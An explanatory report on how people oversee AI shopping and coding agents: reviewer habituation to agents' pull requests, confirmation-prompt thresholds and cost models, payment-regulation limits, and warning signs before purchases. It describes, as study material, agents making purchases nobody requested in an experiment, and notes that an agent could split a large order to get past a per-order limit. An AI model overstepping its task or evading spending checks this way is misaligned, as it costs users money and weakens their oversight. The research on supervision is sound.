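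### Four hundred repeat reviewers

People also review agents' finished work. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back for changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied agents' pull requests to public projects during the first seven months of 2025. They took 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten, 11,429 reviews in all, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

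Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval also rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviewers' histories to 42.4% in the last. Even then, reviewers withheld approval more often than they gave it, usually by leaving only comments. These rates are far below the 97% approval rate for permission requests.

About 52% of reviewers approved more over time, 28% approved less and 20% didn't change. Yu and colleagues also report that 65% approved more and 35% approved less, but this counts only reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points.

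| Agent | Repeat reviewers | Early approval rate | Later change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| OpenAI Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's reviewers clearly became more approving. For the other three agents, the true change could be zero. The Codex and Cursor groups are so small that their true change could also be as large as Copilot's.

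Reviewers also wrote less. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the number of words from 18.6 to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more (correlation −0.56).

Yu and colleagues base their case for habituation mainly on these comments. They argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which they attribute to longer queues. They conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the evidence best, but acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved.

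### Less checking or better code?

The fall in comments doesn't prove that reviewers checked less, because they mostly comment when they find something to discuss. If the code got better, they would approve more and comment less, and those who saw the most improvement would change the most. Trust can also justify less checking, because under Herley's rule, from research on security advice, checking is worth less time when errors are rarer.

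Yu and colleagues also found that, in the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose. Reviewers therefore hadn't become more lenient about everything, but the same divergence would appear if the agents had improved. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, but size is a poor measure of quality.

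The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, which is the most useful evidence against the explanation that agents simply improved. However, each reviewer's count rises over time, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers who also assign the agent its tasks may learn which ones it does well. Its work for them would then improve with their experience, even if they checked it as carefully as ever.

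A simple equation shows why approval data can't decide between the explanations. If reviewers never send back sound code, then

share sent back = error rate × catch rate

The share of pull requests sent back would halve if the error rate halved or if reviewers caught errors half as often. The table shows what each explanation would imply for the observed fall from 11.2% to 5.6%, assuming that 20 of every 100 pull requests were faulty at the start.

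| Per 100 pull requests | Faulty | Sent back | Faulty but not sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 20 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Later, if the agents improved | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Later, if reviewers checked less | 20 | 5.6 | 14.4 |

The explanations differ in the last column, which Yu and colleagues couldn't observe. Researchers could estimate it by tracking how many approved changes later caused bugs or had to be undone. They could also plant errors, as Anthropic's vendor did, so that they know the error rate and can directly measure how many errors reviewers catch. The timing of increases in approval would also help. If people are responding to quality, approval should jump when a company releases a better model, whereas if they are habituating, it should rise gradually between releases. Habituated reviewers should also become stricter for a while after a holiday.

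Developers describe both causes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards.

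Of the respondents, 31.8% said they watched the agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which is consistent with justified trust. People also said they adjusted to the stakes, and 76.6% reported checking more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra system privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since fatigue and deadlines also produce them. If a shopping agent stopped asking about coffee because the user had approved it ten times, it might be relying on approvals the user gave without thinking.

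People probably overstate how carefully they check requests. In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups are different and the survey relied on volunteers from professional networks and online forums.

People who still check purchases could also catch fewer mistakes over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that relying on automation for a long time erodes the skills needed to supervise it. The paper bases this on earlier research on automation rather than new data on agents. Shopping might work the same way. Someone who hasn't compared coffee prices for a year may read the total on the confirmation screen without realizing it is high.

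### Two purchases nobody asked for

The closest evidence on purchases comes from an experiment with people who don't work in software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed 113 participants who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the task and included two purchases, travel insurance for $12 and an airport lounge pass for $25.

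Yan compared three groups. The first approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Approval for every action | Review by a model | Own rules |
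|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They blocked significantly fewer than people who approved every action individually, but their difference from the model's group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned all the later recruits to the rules group, where they made up 19 of 35 members. This weakens the randomisation, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

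Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision to them later, and then they often said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically.

People in the rules group saw the request only if they had an "ask" rule, so the group's approval rates may partly reflect who answered. This can't explain the whole gap for the two purchases. Of the 35 people in the group, 31 chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of those approved the insurance. Even if the four who didn't choose "ask" would all have refused it, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 35% of those who answered every request.

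Fewer requests didn't make people stricter either. The model asked participants about all seven unrequested actions and three that the task required, so 70% of its requests concerned a real overstep, compared with 39% when people were asked about every action. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions when the model chose what to ask about and 40% when they were asked about everything, although they should have approved fewer in the first case if people pay more attention when more requests matter. But participants spent only about two minutes on the requests, which may not have been long enough to learn how useful they were.

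Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Travel insurance is reasonable to want before a trip, and nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. The rules group's responses are more telling. In 56 cases, participants in that group were asked to approve something they had earlier said the agent should never do, and they approved 24 of those requests. Yan's data can't show whether they had changed their minds or stopped paying attention.

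Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the least. A shopping agent's provider therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to tell whether its confirmation prompts catch mistakes.

The experiment also leaves out the mistakes that are hardest to notice, such as trail shoes in the wrong size, which look like the shoes the user asked for. An unrequested lounge pass, by contrast, stands out to anyone who remembers the task. Participants did not spend their own money or return the following week.

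None of these studies followed people through months of approving real purchases. Meta and Stripe are well placed to do so, because Muse asks before every order and Link covers some returns. They could check how long users spent reviewing orders they later returned as the wrong item.

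## Above what price should an agent ask?

ChatGPT Wallet and Muse ask the user to confirm every order. A price threshold would let them buy cheap items without asking. The right threshold depends on how often orders go wrong, how often users notice, how much a mistake costs and how disruptive the confirmation is.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, d the catch rate, L the loss the buyer is left with after any refund, and c the cost of interrupting the user. A prompt stops a wrong order with probability p × d, and each one it stops saves L. Asking therefore pays when

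p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the break-even loss:

L = c / (p × d)

If a mistake would cost less than this, the agent should buy without asking.

This example assumes that 2 orders in 100 are wrong, half the rate in the earlier examples, and that each interruption costs 0.20 euros, which is 36 seconds of a user's time at 20 euros an hour. If users catch 60% of wrong orders, the break-even loss is 0.20 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about 17 euros. If they catch 10%, it is 100 euros. If they catch 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, it is about 74 euros.

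The agent should ask careless users less often, even though they need more protection, because a prompt does little to protect them and still takes up their time.

The break-even loss refers to what the buyer would lose from a wrong order, which can differ from the price. If the running shoes at 94.95 euros come with a free return that takes half an hour, the buyer loses about 10 euros' worth of time, too little to justify a prompt even under the 17-euro rule. With a non-refundable concert ticket at the same price, the buyer could lose the full 94.95 euros. A price threshold is easy to understand but only a rough substitute for the loss. If a wrong order costs the buyer half its price on average, the break-even losses of 17 and 100 euros correspond to prices of about 33 and 200 euros.

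The threshold should also rise as agents improve. If the error rate halves to 1 in 100, the break-even loss doubles. It also doubles if each interruption costs twice as much, and 0.20 euros per interruption may well be too low. If one prompt in 20 reaches the user too late and they miss a bargain worth 4 euros, that adds another 0.20 euros to the average cost of a prompt.

### Each extra prompt weakens the others

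The rule above uses a fixed catch rate, but the rate probably falls as the user sees more prompts. In the app store experiment, students refused fewer risky apps as they saw more permission lists. A prompt about groceries would then also make the user a little more likely to miss a mistake in the laptop order.

The invented month below shows how large that cost can be. It has 13 orders, which matches the earlier shopper's 156 a year, and the price of the shoes is rounded to 95 euros.

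| Week | Orders, in sequence (euros) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee 14, batteries 4, groceries 62 |
| 2 | Socks 12, running shoes 95, groceries 58 |
| 3 | Phone case 18, book 22, groceries 66 |
| 4 | Toaster 40, detergent 9, groceries 60 |
| 5 | Laptop 900 |

Suppose a wrong order costs half its price. Suppose also that a user who gets one prompt a month catches 60% of wrong orders, and that each additional monthly prompt lowers this rate by 4 percentage points. With 13 prompts a month, the user catches 12%.

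| The agent asks about | Prompts | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of prompts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop only | 1 | 60% | €5.40 | €0.20 | €5.20 |
| The laptop and the shoes | 2 | 56% | €5.57 | €0.40 | €5.17 |
| Orders above 50 euros | 6 | 40% | €4.96 | €1.20 | €3.76 |
| Orders above 33 euros | 7 | 36% | €4.61 | €1.40 | €3.21 |
| Every order | 13 | 12% | €1.63 | €2.60 | −€0.97 |

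An agent provider that assumed a 60% catch rate would set the threshold at 33 euros and send seven prompts, which would cut the actual catch rate to 36%. If it kept measuring the catch rate and recalculating, it would settle on a threshold of 50 euros and six prompts, where the catch rate and the threshold are consistent. Six prompts is still too many, because the recalculated rule ignores how each prompt lowers the catch rate on the others. Asking only about the laptop would be worth about 1.40 euros more.

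To include that effect, let n be the number of prompts the agent already sends, d(n) the catch rate at that number, and S the total loss at stake in the orders they cover. One more prompt pays only when

p × d(n+1) × L > c + p × [d(n) − d(n+1)] × S

The last term is the extra loss on orders that the user checks less well because of the added prompt. For the second prompt, about the shoes, L is 47.50 euros and S is the 450 euros at stake on the laptop. The prompt saves 0.02 × 0.56 × 47.50, or about 53 cents. It costs 20 cents in interruption and 36 cents through a lower catch rate on the laptop, slightly more than it saves. The break-even price for this prompt is 100 euros, or about 36 euros if only the interruption is counted.

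In a month without the laptop, there is less to protect, so the best threshold falls to 60 euros. This results in three prompts, which is slightly better than four, but the simple rule would still require six prompts.

The steep decline in the catch rate is the weakest assumption here. Shoppers' attention can recover in the days between prompts, and if the catch rate stayed at 60%, all seven prompts would be worthwhile. People may also look harder at large amounts, as most of the surveyed developers said they did with risky actions. In that case, asking about the shoes would have less effect on how carefully they check the laptop. The best policy in the table saves only about 5 euros a month, all of it on the laptop, so a provider has little reason to tune the threshold to the nearest euro.

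### Per order, since the last approval, or per month

A threshold can apply to each order, to total spending since the user's last approval, or to spending over a period such as a month. The next table applies each kind of limit to the same 13 orders. Under the cumulative rule, the agent asks when an order would bring its unapproved spending above 100 euros, and each approval resets the total. Under the monthly rule, it can spend 300 euros a month without asking and must ask about any order that exceeds what is left of that amount.

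| Limit | Prompts | Share of spending the user reviews | Spent without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 euros per order | 7 | 94% | €79 |
| 50 euros per order | 6 | 91% | €119 |
| 100 euros per order | 1 | 66% | €460 |
| 100 euros since the last approval | 4 | 82% | €239 |
| 300 euros per month | 4 | 78% | €294 |

The 100-euro limit per order does well because most of the money went on one item. But it leaves 12 orders unchecked, and an agent could get past it by splitting a large order into several small ones.

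The cost model also assumes that each order goes wrong independently, but faulty software often repeats the same error. Suppose an agent orders the same 14-euro coffee 40 times in one night, for a total of 560 euros. A 100-euro limit per order would let all 40 through. The cumulative limit would stop the agent at the eighth order, and the monthly limit would stop it at the twenty-second.

In ordinary months, the drawback of a running total is that the agent asks about whichever order happens to push the total over the limit. Under the monthly limit, the agent buys the 95-euro shoes without asking in week 2 but asks about the 40-euro toaster in week 4. Under the cumulative limit, the user reviews the groceries in week 3 but not the phone case or the book bought just before. The prompt could also list those earlier orders, while the user still has time to return them.

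Combining two limits seems better than using any single one. The agent could ask about each order above a fairly high price, and a looser limit on the running total could catch a fault that repeats.

### Thresholds in payment rules

Payment regulators use limits on the size of a payment to decide when a bank must verify who is paying. In Europe, they also use limits on the running total since the last check. These checks are meant to prevent fraud, not to catch mistakes in the cart, so the amounts don't transfer directly to confirmation prompts.

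| Rule | Amount allowed without the check | Running limit | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, remote payments | €30 | €100 or five payments | Unchanged, with reform pending |
| EU, contactless payments | €50 | €150 or five payments | Unchanged, with reform pending |
| EU, low-risk remote payments | €100, €250 or €500, depending on the fraud rate | None | Unchanged, with reform pending |
| UK, remote payments | £25 | £85 or five payments | Version dated January 2021 |
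| UK, contactless payments | Set by each firm | Set by each firm | £100 national cap removed in March |
| India, recurring payments | 15,000 rupees, more for some bills | None | Rules merged and extended to payments abroad |

The European limits are exemptions from strong customer authentication in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). A bank may skip the check but doesn't have to. For a remote payment to be exempt, the payer must have spent no more than 100 euros, or made no more than five payments, since the last check.

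In the invented month, six orders cost 30 euros or less, and the bank could approve all of them without a check. These small orders never reach the 100-euro running limit, because larger orders keep triggering a check that resets the count. Someone who buys only small things could reach it.

Under the risk-based exemption, the limit depends on the payment provider's fraud rate. For cards, a provider can skip the check on payments up to 100 euros if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, up to 250 euros at 0.06%, and up to 500 euros at 0.01%. It must also find no warning signs, such as an unusual location. A bank that met the 0.13% threshold could skip the check on every order in the month except the laptop.

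As in the cost model, the limit rises as the error rate falls. At the three limits, the expected fraud loss on a single payment is about 13, 15 and 5 cents. With a constant cost of interruption, the simple rule would allow a much higher limit in the last tier, so the regulation is stricter with large payments than that rule.

Providers that use this exemption must have their fraud rates and risk model audited at least once a year. Agent providers could voluntarily do the same and qualify for a higher threshold by showing an auditor how often their agents' orders are wrong. They couldn't use the existing fraud rate for this, because it doesn't count mistakes such as ordering shoes in the wrong size.

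Two other European exemptions have no price limit. The first lets a payer put a shop on a list of trusted payees and authenticate only when creating or changing the list. The second lets a payer authenticate once, at the start, for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that trusted-payee lists might suit agents, because confirming every action would reduce the time they save. But if the list were the only check, an agent could buy the 900-euro laptop from a trusted electronics shop as easily as the batteries.

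The UK has its own version of the remote exemption, set out in *Article 16 Low-value transactions* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the FCA removed the national £100 cap on contactless payments on 19 March 2026 to give banks more flexibility, so customers may now have different limits.

India's rules for payments that customers authorise in advance, such as subscriptions, come closest to pre-approval for agents. Under the central bank's 2026 framework, customers pass an extra check, such as a one-time passcode, when they register the instruction and when they make the first payment. Later payments of up to 15,000 rupees need no further check, according to Zee News' *RBI's latest e-mandate rules allow recurring payments up to Rs 15000*. The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual funds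 and credit card bills. A higher limit makes sense for these payments because they usually go to a payee the customer already knows.

Under the Indian framework, the card issuer must also tell the customer the merchant, amount and date at least 24 hours before each payment, with a few exceptions such as topping up a road-toll tag. If the customer ignores the notice, the payment goes through, as with Amazon's auto-buy. Opting out takes more effort because the customer must pass the extra check.

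When the amount of a recurring payment varies, the issuer must let the customer set a maximum, according to The Indian Express' *Reserve Bank of India revises e-mandate norms*. However, Zee News reports that the customer's other limits don't apply to these payments, so someone who has capped their card at 5,000 rupees could still be charged 12,000 rupees for a subscription.

Most of this framework consolidated earlier circulars. The main extension is to recurring cross-border payments, according to Mint's *RBI updates e-mandate norms*. In November 2026 the central bank also published draft rules that would let customers set transaction limits and block all outgoing debits with a "Stop Switch" (Business Standard, *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud*, 2026). Four days later it consolidated its card rules and kept the existing contactless limits (Business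 Standard, *RBI consolidates card payment rules, reinforces safeguards on tokenisation*, 2026).

Europe's amounts are likely to change. The Council of the EU adopted its position on a new payment regulation on 29 October 2026, and The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) says the European Parliament still had to adopt the text. A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR* says new technical standards will then replace the current ones and adjust the exemptions, possibly with separate thresholds for consumers. PwC Legal expects most of the standards within 12 to 18 months after the law enters into force, so the 30-euro limit will probably last into 2028.

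### Nine pizzas and two caps

In November 2026, an AI agent in Britain bought nine pizzas from Papa John's and paid directly from a customer's Lloyds Bank account. The payment company TrueLayer ran the trial with Lloyds in the FCA's sandbox, where firms test new products under the regulator's supervision. The agent used a variable recurring payment, which permits a payment provider to take repeated payments of varying amounts from a bank account (Tech.eu, *Papa John's pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent*, 2026).

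The customer set up a mandate once in the banking app, and the agent never received a password. The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* reports that customers could choose limits per merchant or per period and cancel the mandate at any time. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* describes the limits on the pizza order as maximums per transaction and per month. Lloyds checked each payment against the limits and would have declined anything above them, so a fault in the agent couldn't have raised the limits.

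The trial used a confirmation as well as caps. According to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*, the customer told the agent the occasion and dietary requirements, the agent suggested an order, and the group confirmed it before the agent paid. The trial therefore showed that a bank can enforce limits on an agent, but it did not show how well people do with limits and no confirmation. A cap would also have allowed pepperoni pizzas for a group of vegetarians if the price was the same.

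A cap that declines payments needs to be set at a different amount from a threshold that triggers a question. In the invented month, a bank cap of 100 euros per order would block the laptop, and the user would have to raise it. A cap of 1,000 euros would allow the laptop but would also let every smaller order through. The user could set the bank's cap at the most they could bear to lose, and the agent's threshold at the much lower price above which a question is worth asking.

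One of Link's routes in the UK has Muse pay with a virtual card limited to the approved purchase. Media Drum World therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts the pizza mandate with Muse, which it describes as paying by card without a built-in ceiling. But the card's limit comes from the approval, so if Muse users could switch off the approval, they would need another cap.

TrueLayer said the pizza order was the first time an AI agent had paid a named British retailer this way. GoCardless (2026), another bank payment company, had already announced an agent-assisted donation on 22 September. Donors chose to give £5, £10 or £15 a month and then entered their bank details, so the agent had no budget to spend at its discretion. A donor who picks £10 authorises £120 a year with one decision, but knows the amount and the recipient in advance.

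GoCardless, which sells recurring payment services, also says that 64% of UK consumers are open to AI managing their recurring payments if they keep control over "limits or final approval". That wording covers both people who want to approve every order and people who may be happy with a monthly limit and no prompts.

A monthly budget may also make mistakes cost the buyer more. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a buyer who gives an agent £100 a month doesn't specifically authorise each payment, so it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised and who bears the loss. If banks treat everything within the budget as authorised, the buyer will recover less when an order is wrong and the shop won't take it back. L is then higher for those orders, so the agent should start asking at a lower price.

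## What other signs should make an agent pause?

A price threshold would let through a 12-euro phone case from a fake shop, or a 5-euro trial that becomes a 30-euro monthly subscription. To catch such orders, an agent can look for other warning signs before it pays. Each sign below points to a particular mistake but also appears in orders that are fine.

| Sign | Mistake it can catch | When the order is fine anyway |
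|---|---|---|
| New merchant or payee | A fake shop, or one that refuses returns | The usual shop has sold out |
| New category | A misread instruction | The user needs something for the first time |
| Unusual price or quantity | 40 bags of coffee instead of 4 | The user is stocking up for a party |
| Recurring charge | A subscription the user took for a single purchase | The user asked for a subscription |
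| Non-refundable item | Any mistake, because nobody can undo it | The user always books the cheapest fare |
| Changed address | A parcel sent to an old flat or to a thief | The order is a gift |
| Claimed urgency | A purchase rushed through before the agent has checked the product | It really is the last pair |
| Weak product evidence | Shoes that may not suit the user's feet | The shop writes short descriptions |
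| The agent's own uncertainty | A wrong guess between two similar models | Either model would do |

Most of these signs mean a mistake is more likely, but a no-refund rule makes a mistake more expensive, which raises the loss L in the cost model.

The trail shoes in size 40 could come from a familiar shop at a normal price. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to compare the size with the user's earlier orders or check the product page to see whether the shoe suits pavements.

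Ordinary code can check whether a merchant is new or a charge repeats. Judging a product description or estimating the agent's own uncertainty takes a language model, and uncertainty is a less reliable sign. Yan tested a model that sorted software tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting files, so that a user could forbid a whole category. The model let through 14% of the tools that a ban should have stopped. Referring its low-confidence answers to the user cut this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that were needlessly stopped or asked about from 4% to 7%. The remaining 11% got through because the model had given its wrong answers high confidence, so they were never referred to the user.

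### Liking an item and permitting its purchase

*Preference Is Not Permission*, a paper from ZOZO Research in Tokyo, tests several of these signs on shopping agents. It distinguishes how well a product suits a user from how far an agent may go in buying it. Fit depends only on the product and the user, while permission also depends on the evidence about the order, such as the product information, return policy and price. An agent can therefore find exactly the right style of shoe and still need to ask.

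The researchers began with real Amazon reviews by shoppers who had raised the same concern, such as poor fit, about at least two purchases. For each shopper, they wrote a case in which everything favoured buying. The product matched the shopper's taste, its description resolved the concern, the price was normal, and the shop accepted returns. They then changed one detail at a time, for example by removing the information about fit or making the sale final, so that any change in an agent's decision had to come from that edit. A few cases combined two or more changes. They built a second set of cases about hotel bookings in the same way.

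Sixteen models decided what to do in these cases under five standing instructions, which ranged from buying only when certain to buying the best match without checking back. Fifteen people acted as the shopper and chose the furthest step they would let the agent take: don't buy, confirm first or buy automatically. They gave 1,110 answers on 270 cases.

When product information was missing or contradictory, the models almost never bought under the most cautious instruction, but they held back only about 60% of the time under the most permissive one. A low-stock notice then made them about 12 percentage points more likely to buy a product with no relevant information, so a seller could use claims of urgency to sell a poorly described product.

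The case for a fixed rule is strongest for final sales. Two people judging the same final-sale case gave the same answer 71% of the time, more often than for any other change, and nearly everyone wanted the agent to confirm first. But under the most permissive instruction, the models held back on only 17% of final-sale clothes and 10% of non-refundable hotel rooms. A wallet or agent provider could enforce this rule in code wherever the merchant states its return policy clearly.

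When the instruction was permissive, price had almost no effect on whether the models bought, as long as it stayed below the user's stated limit. When the price was 20% above the limit, they bought in only 0.4% of cases. A numerical limit therefore seems much safer than relying on the agent to notice that something is expensive.

The models also bought 89% of the items described as a poor match for the shopper's taste. When a seller with no ratings offered a deep, unexplained discount, some models refused to buy under every instruction, while others bought once the instruction was loose enough. People were also divided on that offer, with 24 answers against buying, 23 for confirming and 15 for buying automatically.

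Even when everything favoured the purchase, in 37 of 63 answers people did not give the agent permission to buy automatically. An agent that pauses only at warning signs cannot satisfy people who want to approve even a faultless order, so its provider would need to let them keep a prompt for every purchase.

The researchers also tested a separate check before payment, using a cheaper model that was given only the shopper's concern and the product information. If the information didn't resolve the concern, the check replaced the purchase with a confirmation prompt. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 prompts, compared with 657 if every purchase had required confirmation. Relying on the shopping model's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the weak cases, because some models rated poor evidence as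 adequate.

The perfect result probably overstates how well the check would work in a real shop. The researchers wrote the gaps in the evidence themselves, and the checking model agreed with their labels in 96% of cases. When they tested five models on some of the cases placed in longer, web-style product pages, the difference between purchases with good and weak evidence fell from 65 to 57 points, so the short format alone didn't cause the effect.

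The human answers are weaker evidence. The participants came from the researchers' own network, and two of them were or later became authors, though excluding those two didn't change the main conclusions. Overall agreement was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement reflects consistent differences between people. The participants also didn't spend their own money or receive any parcels.

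### One useful prompt in seven

Suppose that 1% of purchases are wrong, and that a trigger flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 purchases, 10 are wrong and the trigger flags 8 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 good ones. Of roughly 58 prompts, only 8 concern a real mistake, which gives a precision of 14%. In general,

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of orders that are wrong, s is the share of wrong orders that the trigger flags, and f is the share of good orders that it flags.

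If the agent asked about every purchase, only 1% of its prompts would be for wrong orders, so the trigger is a large improvement. But the trigger misses two of the ten wrong orders, so it will stop more mistakes than constant prompts only if users are more than 1.25 times as likely to notice an error when they see fewer prompts. In the invented cost model, users caught 60% of errors at one prompt a month and 12% at thirteen. At those rates, they would stop about five of the ten wrong orders with the trigger and about one if asked about every purchase.

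The same trigger becomes less precise as agents improve.

| Wrong orders per 1,000 | Wrong orders flagged | Good orders flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching the last few mistakes. At 10 wrong orders per 1,000, catching all ten would raise precision from 14% to 17%, while halving the share of good orders flagged would instead raise it to 24%.

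An agent that paused whenever it saw any one of the nine signs would ask too often. If each sign independently flagged 5% of good orders, about 37% of good orders would be flagged at least once. Even if the nine signs together caught every mistake, fewer than 3 in 100 prompts would be useful. The agent would do better to weigh the signs together. For example, it might buy from a new seller without asking, but ask if that seller also offers an unexplained discount and refuses returns.

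### False declines

Card issuers already combine signs in this way. A bank typically uses a model to score each payment for fraud risk, applies its own rules to the score and alerts the customer if the payment looks suspicious, according to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020). If the customer doesn't respond, the alert goes to a fraud specialist. Mastercard bases its fraud score on past transactions, current behaviour and outside risk data. The company claims the score cut false declines by 30% and raised fraud detection by 20%, according to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025).

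A false decline is a legitimate payment that the issuer refuses. Unusual payments are often legitimate, because people's spending changes with their income, lifestyle or address. *A data mining approach using transaction patterns for card fraud detection* (2013) found in its tests that relatively large legitimate purchases could set off false alarms. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) estimated the financial effect of raising a fraud model's precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, from about 12% to 41%. The lower figure is close to the 14% calculated above.

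Banks may tolerate false alarms because each one costs them little directly. The same 2017 analysis assumed that half of wrongly flagged purchases would not go through on the card, and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on those. The average loss is then about 88 cents for each wrongly flagged 100-euro purchase. If a fraudulent payment would cost the bank the full 100 euros, the bank saves money on average by refusing payments with more than about a 0.9% chance of fraud.

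That sum leaves out customers who change cards. Javelin Strategy & Research estimated in 2015 that 15% of cardholders had suffered a false decline in the previous year, and 39% of people who were declined said they had abandoned the card. Javelin put the refused payments at $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. Sellers didn't lose the whole $118 billion, because some of those customers would have paid another way.

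Recent estimates of false declines vary widely, and nobody seems to know the precise size of the problem. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts their global cost at $213 billion in 2025, while PYMNTS's *55% of Banks Are Building a Stronger Database for Payments* gives $430 billion a year in lost sales and says issuers falsely decline 15% of legitimate online transactions. The 15% looks high because Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025) reports that US approval rates, the lowest of any region, had fallen just below 87%, which means banks there refused about 13% of payments for all reasons, including genuine fraud. However, online payments may be declined more often than others.

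PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* argues that when an agent is paying, the user may never see a false decline, and the agent may drop the purchase or switch to another merchant. Because a refusal can lose a legitimate buyer the order, while a confirmation prompt takes them a few seconds, an agent that sees a warning sign should usually ask rather than cancel. It should also tell the user about a declined payment before trying a different shop.

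### New users and approvals given out of habit

For a new user, every merchant and category is new. In the made-up month of 13 orders, a trigger for new categories would flag 10, because only groceries repeat. A user asked about almost everything at the start would also learn that prompts rarely matter, just before the agent has learned enough to ask better questions.

Importing past purchases would help, but it would reduce the user's privacy. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto warns in the Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the card's whole transaction history within seconds, and that the user can't get the data back. A bank or wallet could instead tell the agent only whether the user has paid a given merchant before.

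Other people's preferences help only a little in predicting whether a person would allow an automatic purchase. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, a model based on the other participants' answers was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing that person's most common answer. A model that also used the person's own answers was right 82% of the time.

A model trained only on a person's own answers typically reached 79% accuracy after 30 to 40 answers. Someone who made 13 purchases a month and answered a prompt for each would need two to three months to give that many. Reaching the same accuracy would probably take longer, because everyday orders vary less than the test cases did. What the model learned about one kind of purchase also didn't carry over to another. For the one participant who judged every case, a model trained on clothes and tested on hotels, or the reverse,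 was right only 31% to 32% of the time, no better than guessing among three options.

The participants in that study had to think about each case, whereas real approvals may come from habit. Suppose an agent gets 4 orders in 100 wrong and the user notices only one of them. The agent's log will show 99 approvals and one refusal. If it treats every approval as proof that the order was right, it will estimate its error rate at 1% instead of 4% and ask less often. Once it stops asking about coffee, it will get no more answers that could correct that estimate.

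In Yan's experiment, people who had set "ask" rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about, so an agent that learned from their answers would start making purchases they hadn't requested, such as lounge passes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether users disagree with an agent less over time, which may be a sign that they have become more compliant. A return marked "wrong item" would be better evidence of what the user wanted than their earlier approval.

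An agent could also ask the user to approve a rule it has learned before following it. The fashion-shopping prototype in *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) records whether the customer declared a preference, imported it or received it as a proposal, and when it expires. A shopping agent might ask, "Shall I buy your usual coffee without asking, up to 20 euros, for the next six months?" The user would then make one explicit decision, which is easier to reconsider than fifty quick approvals.

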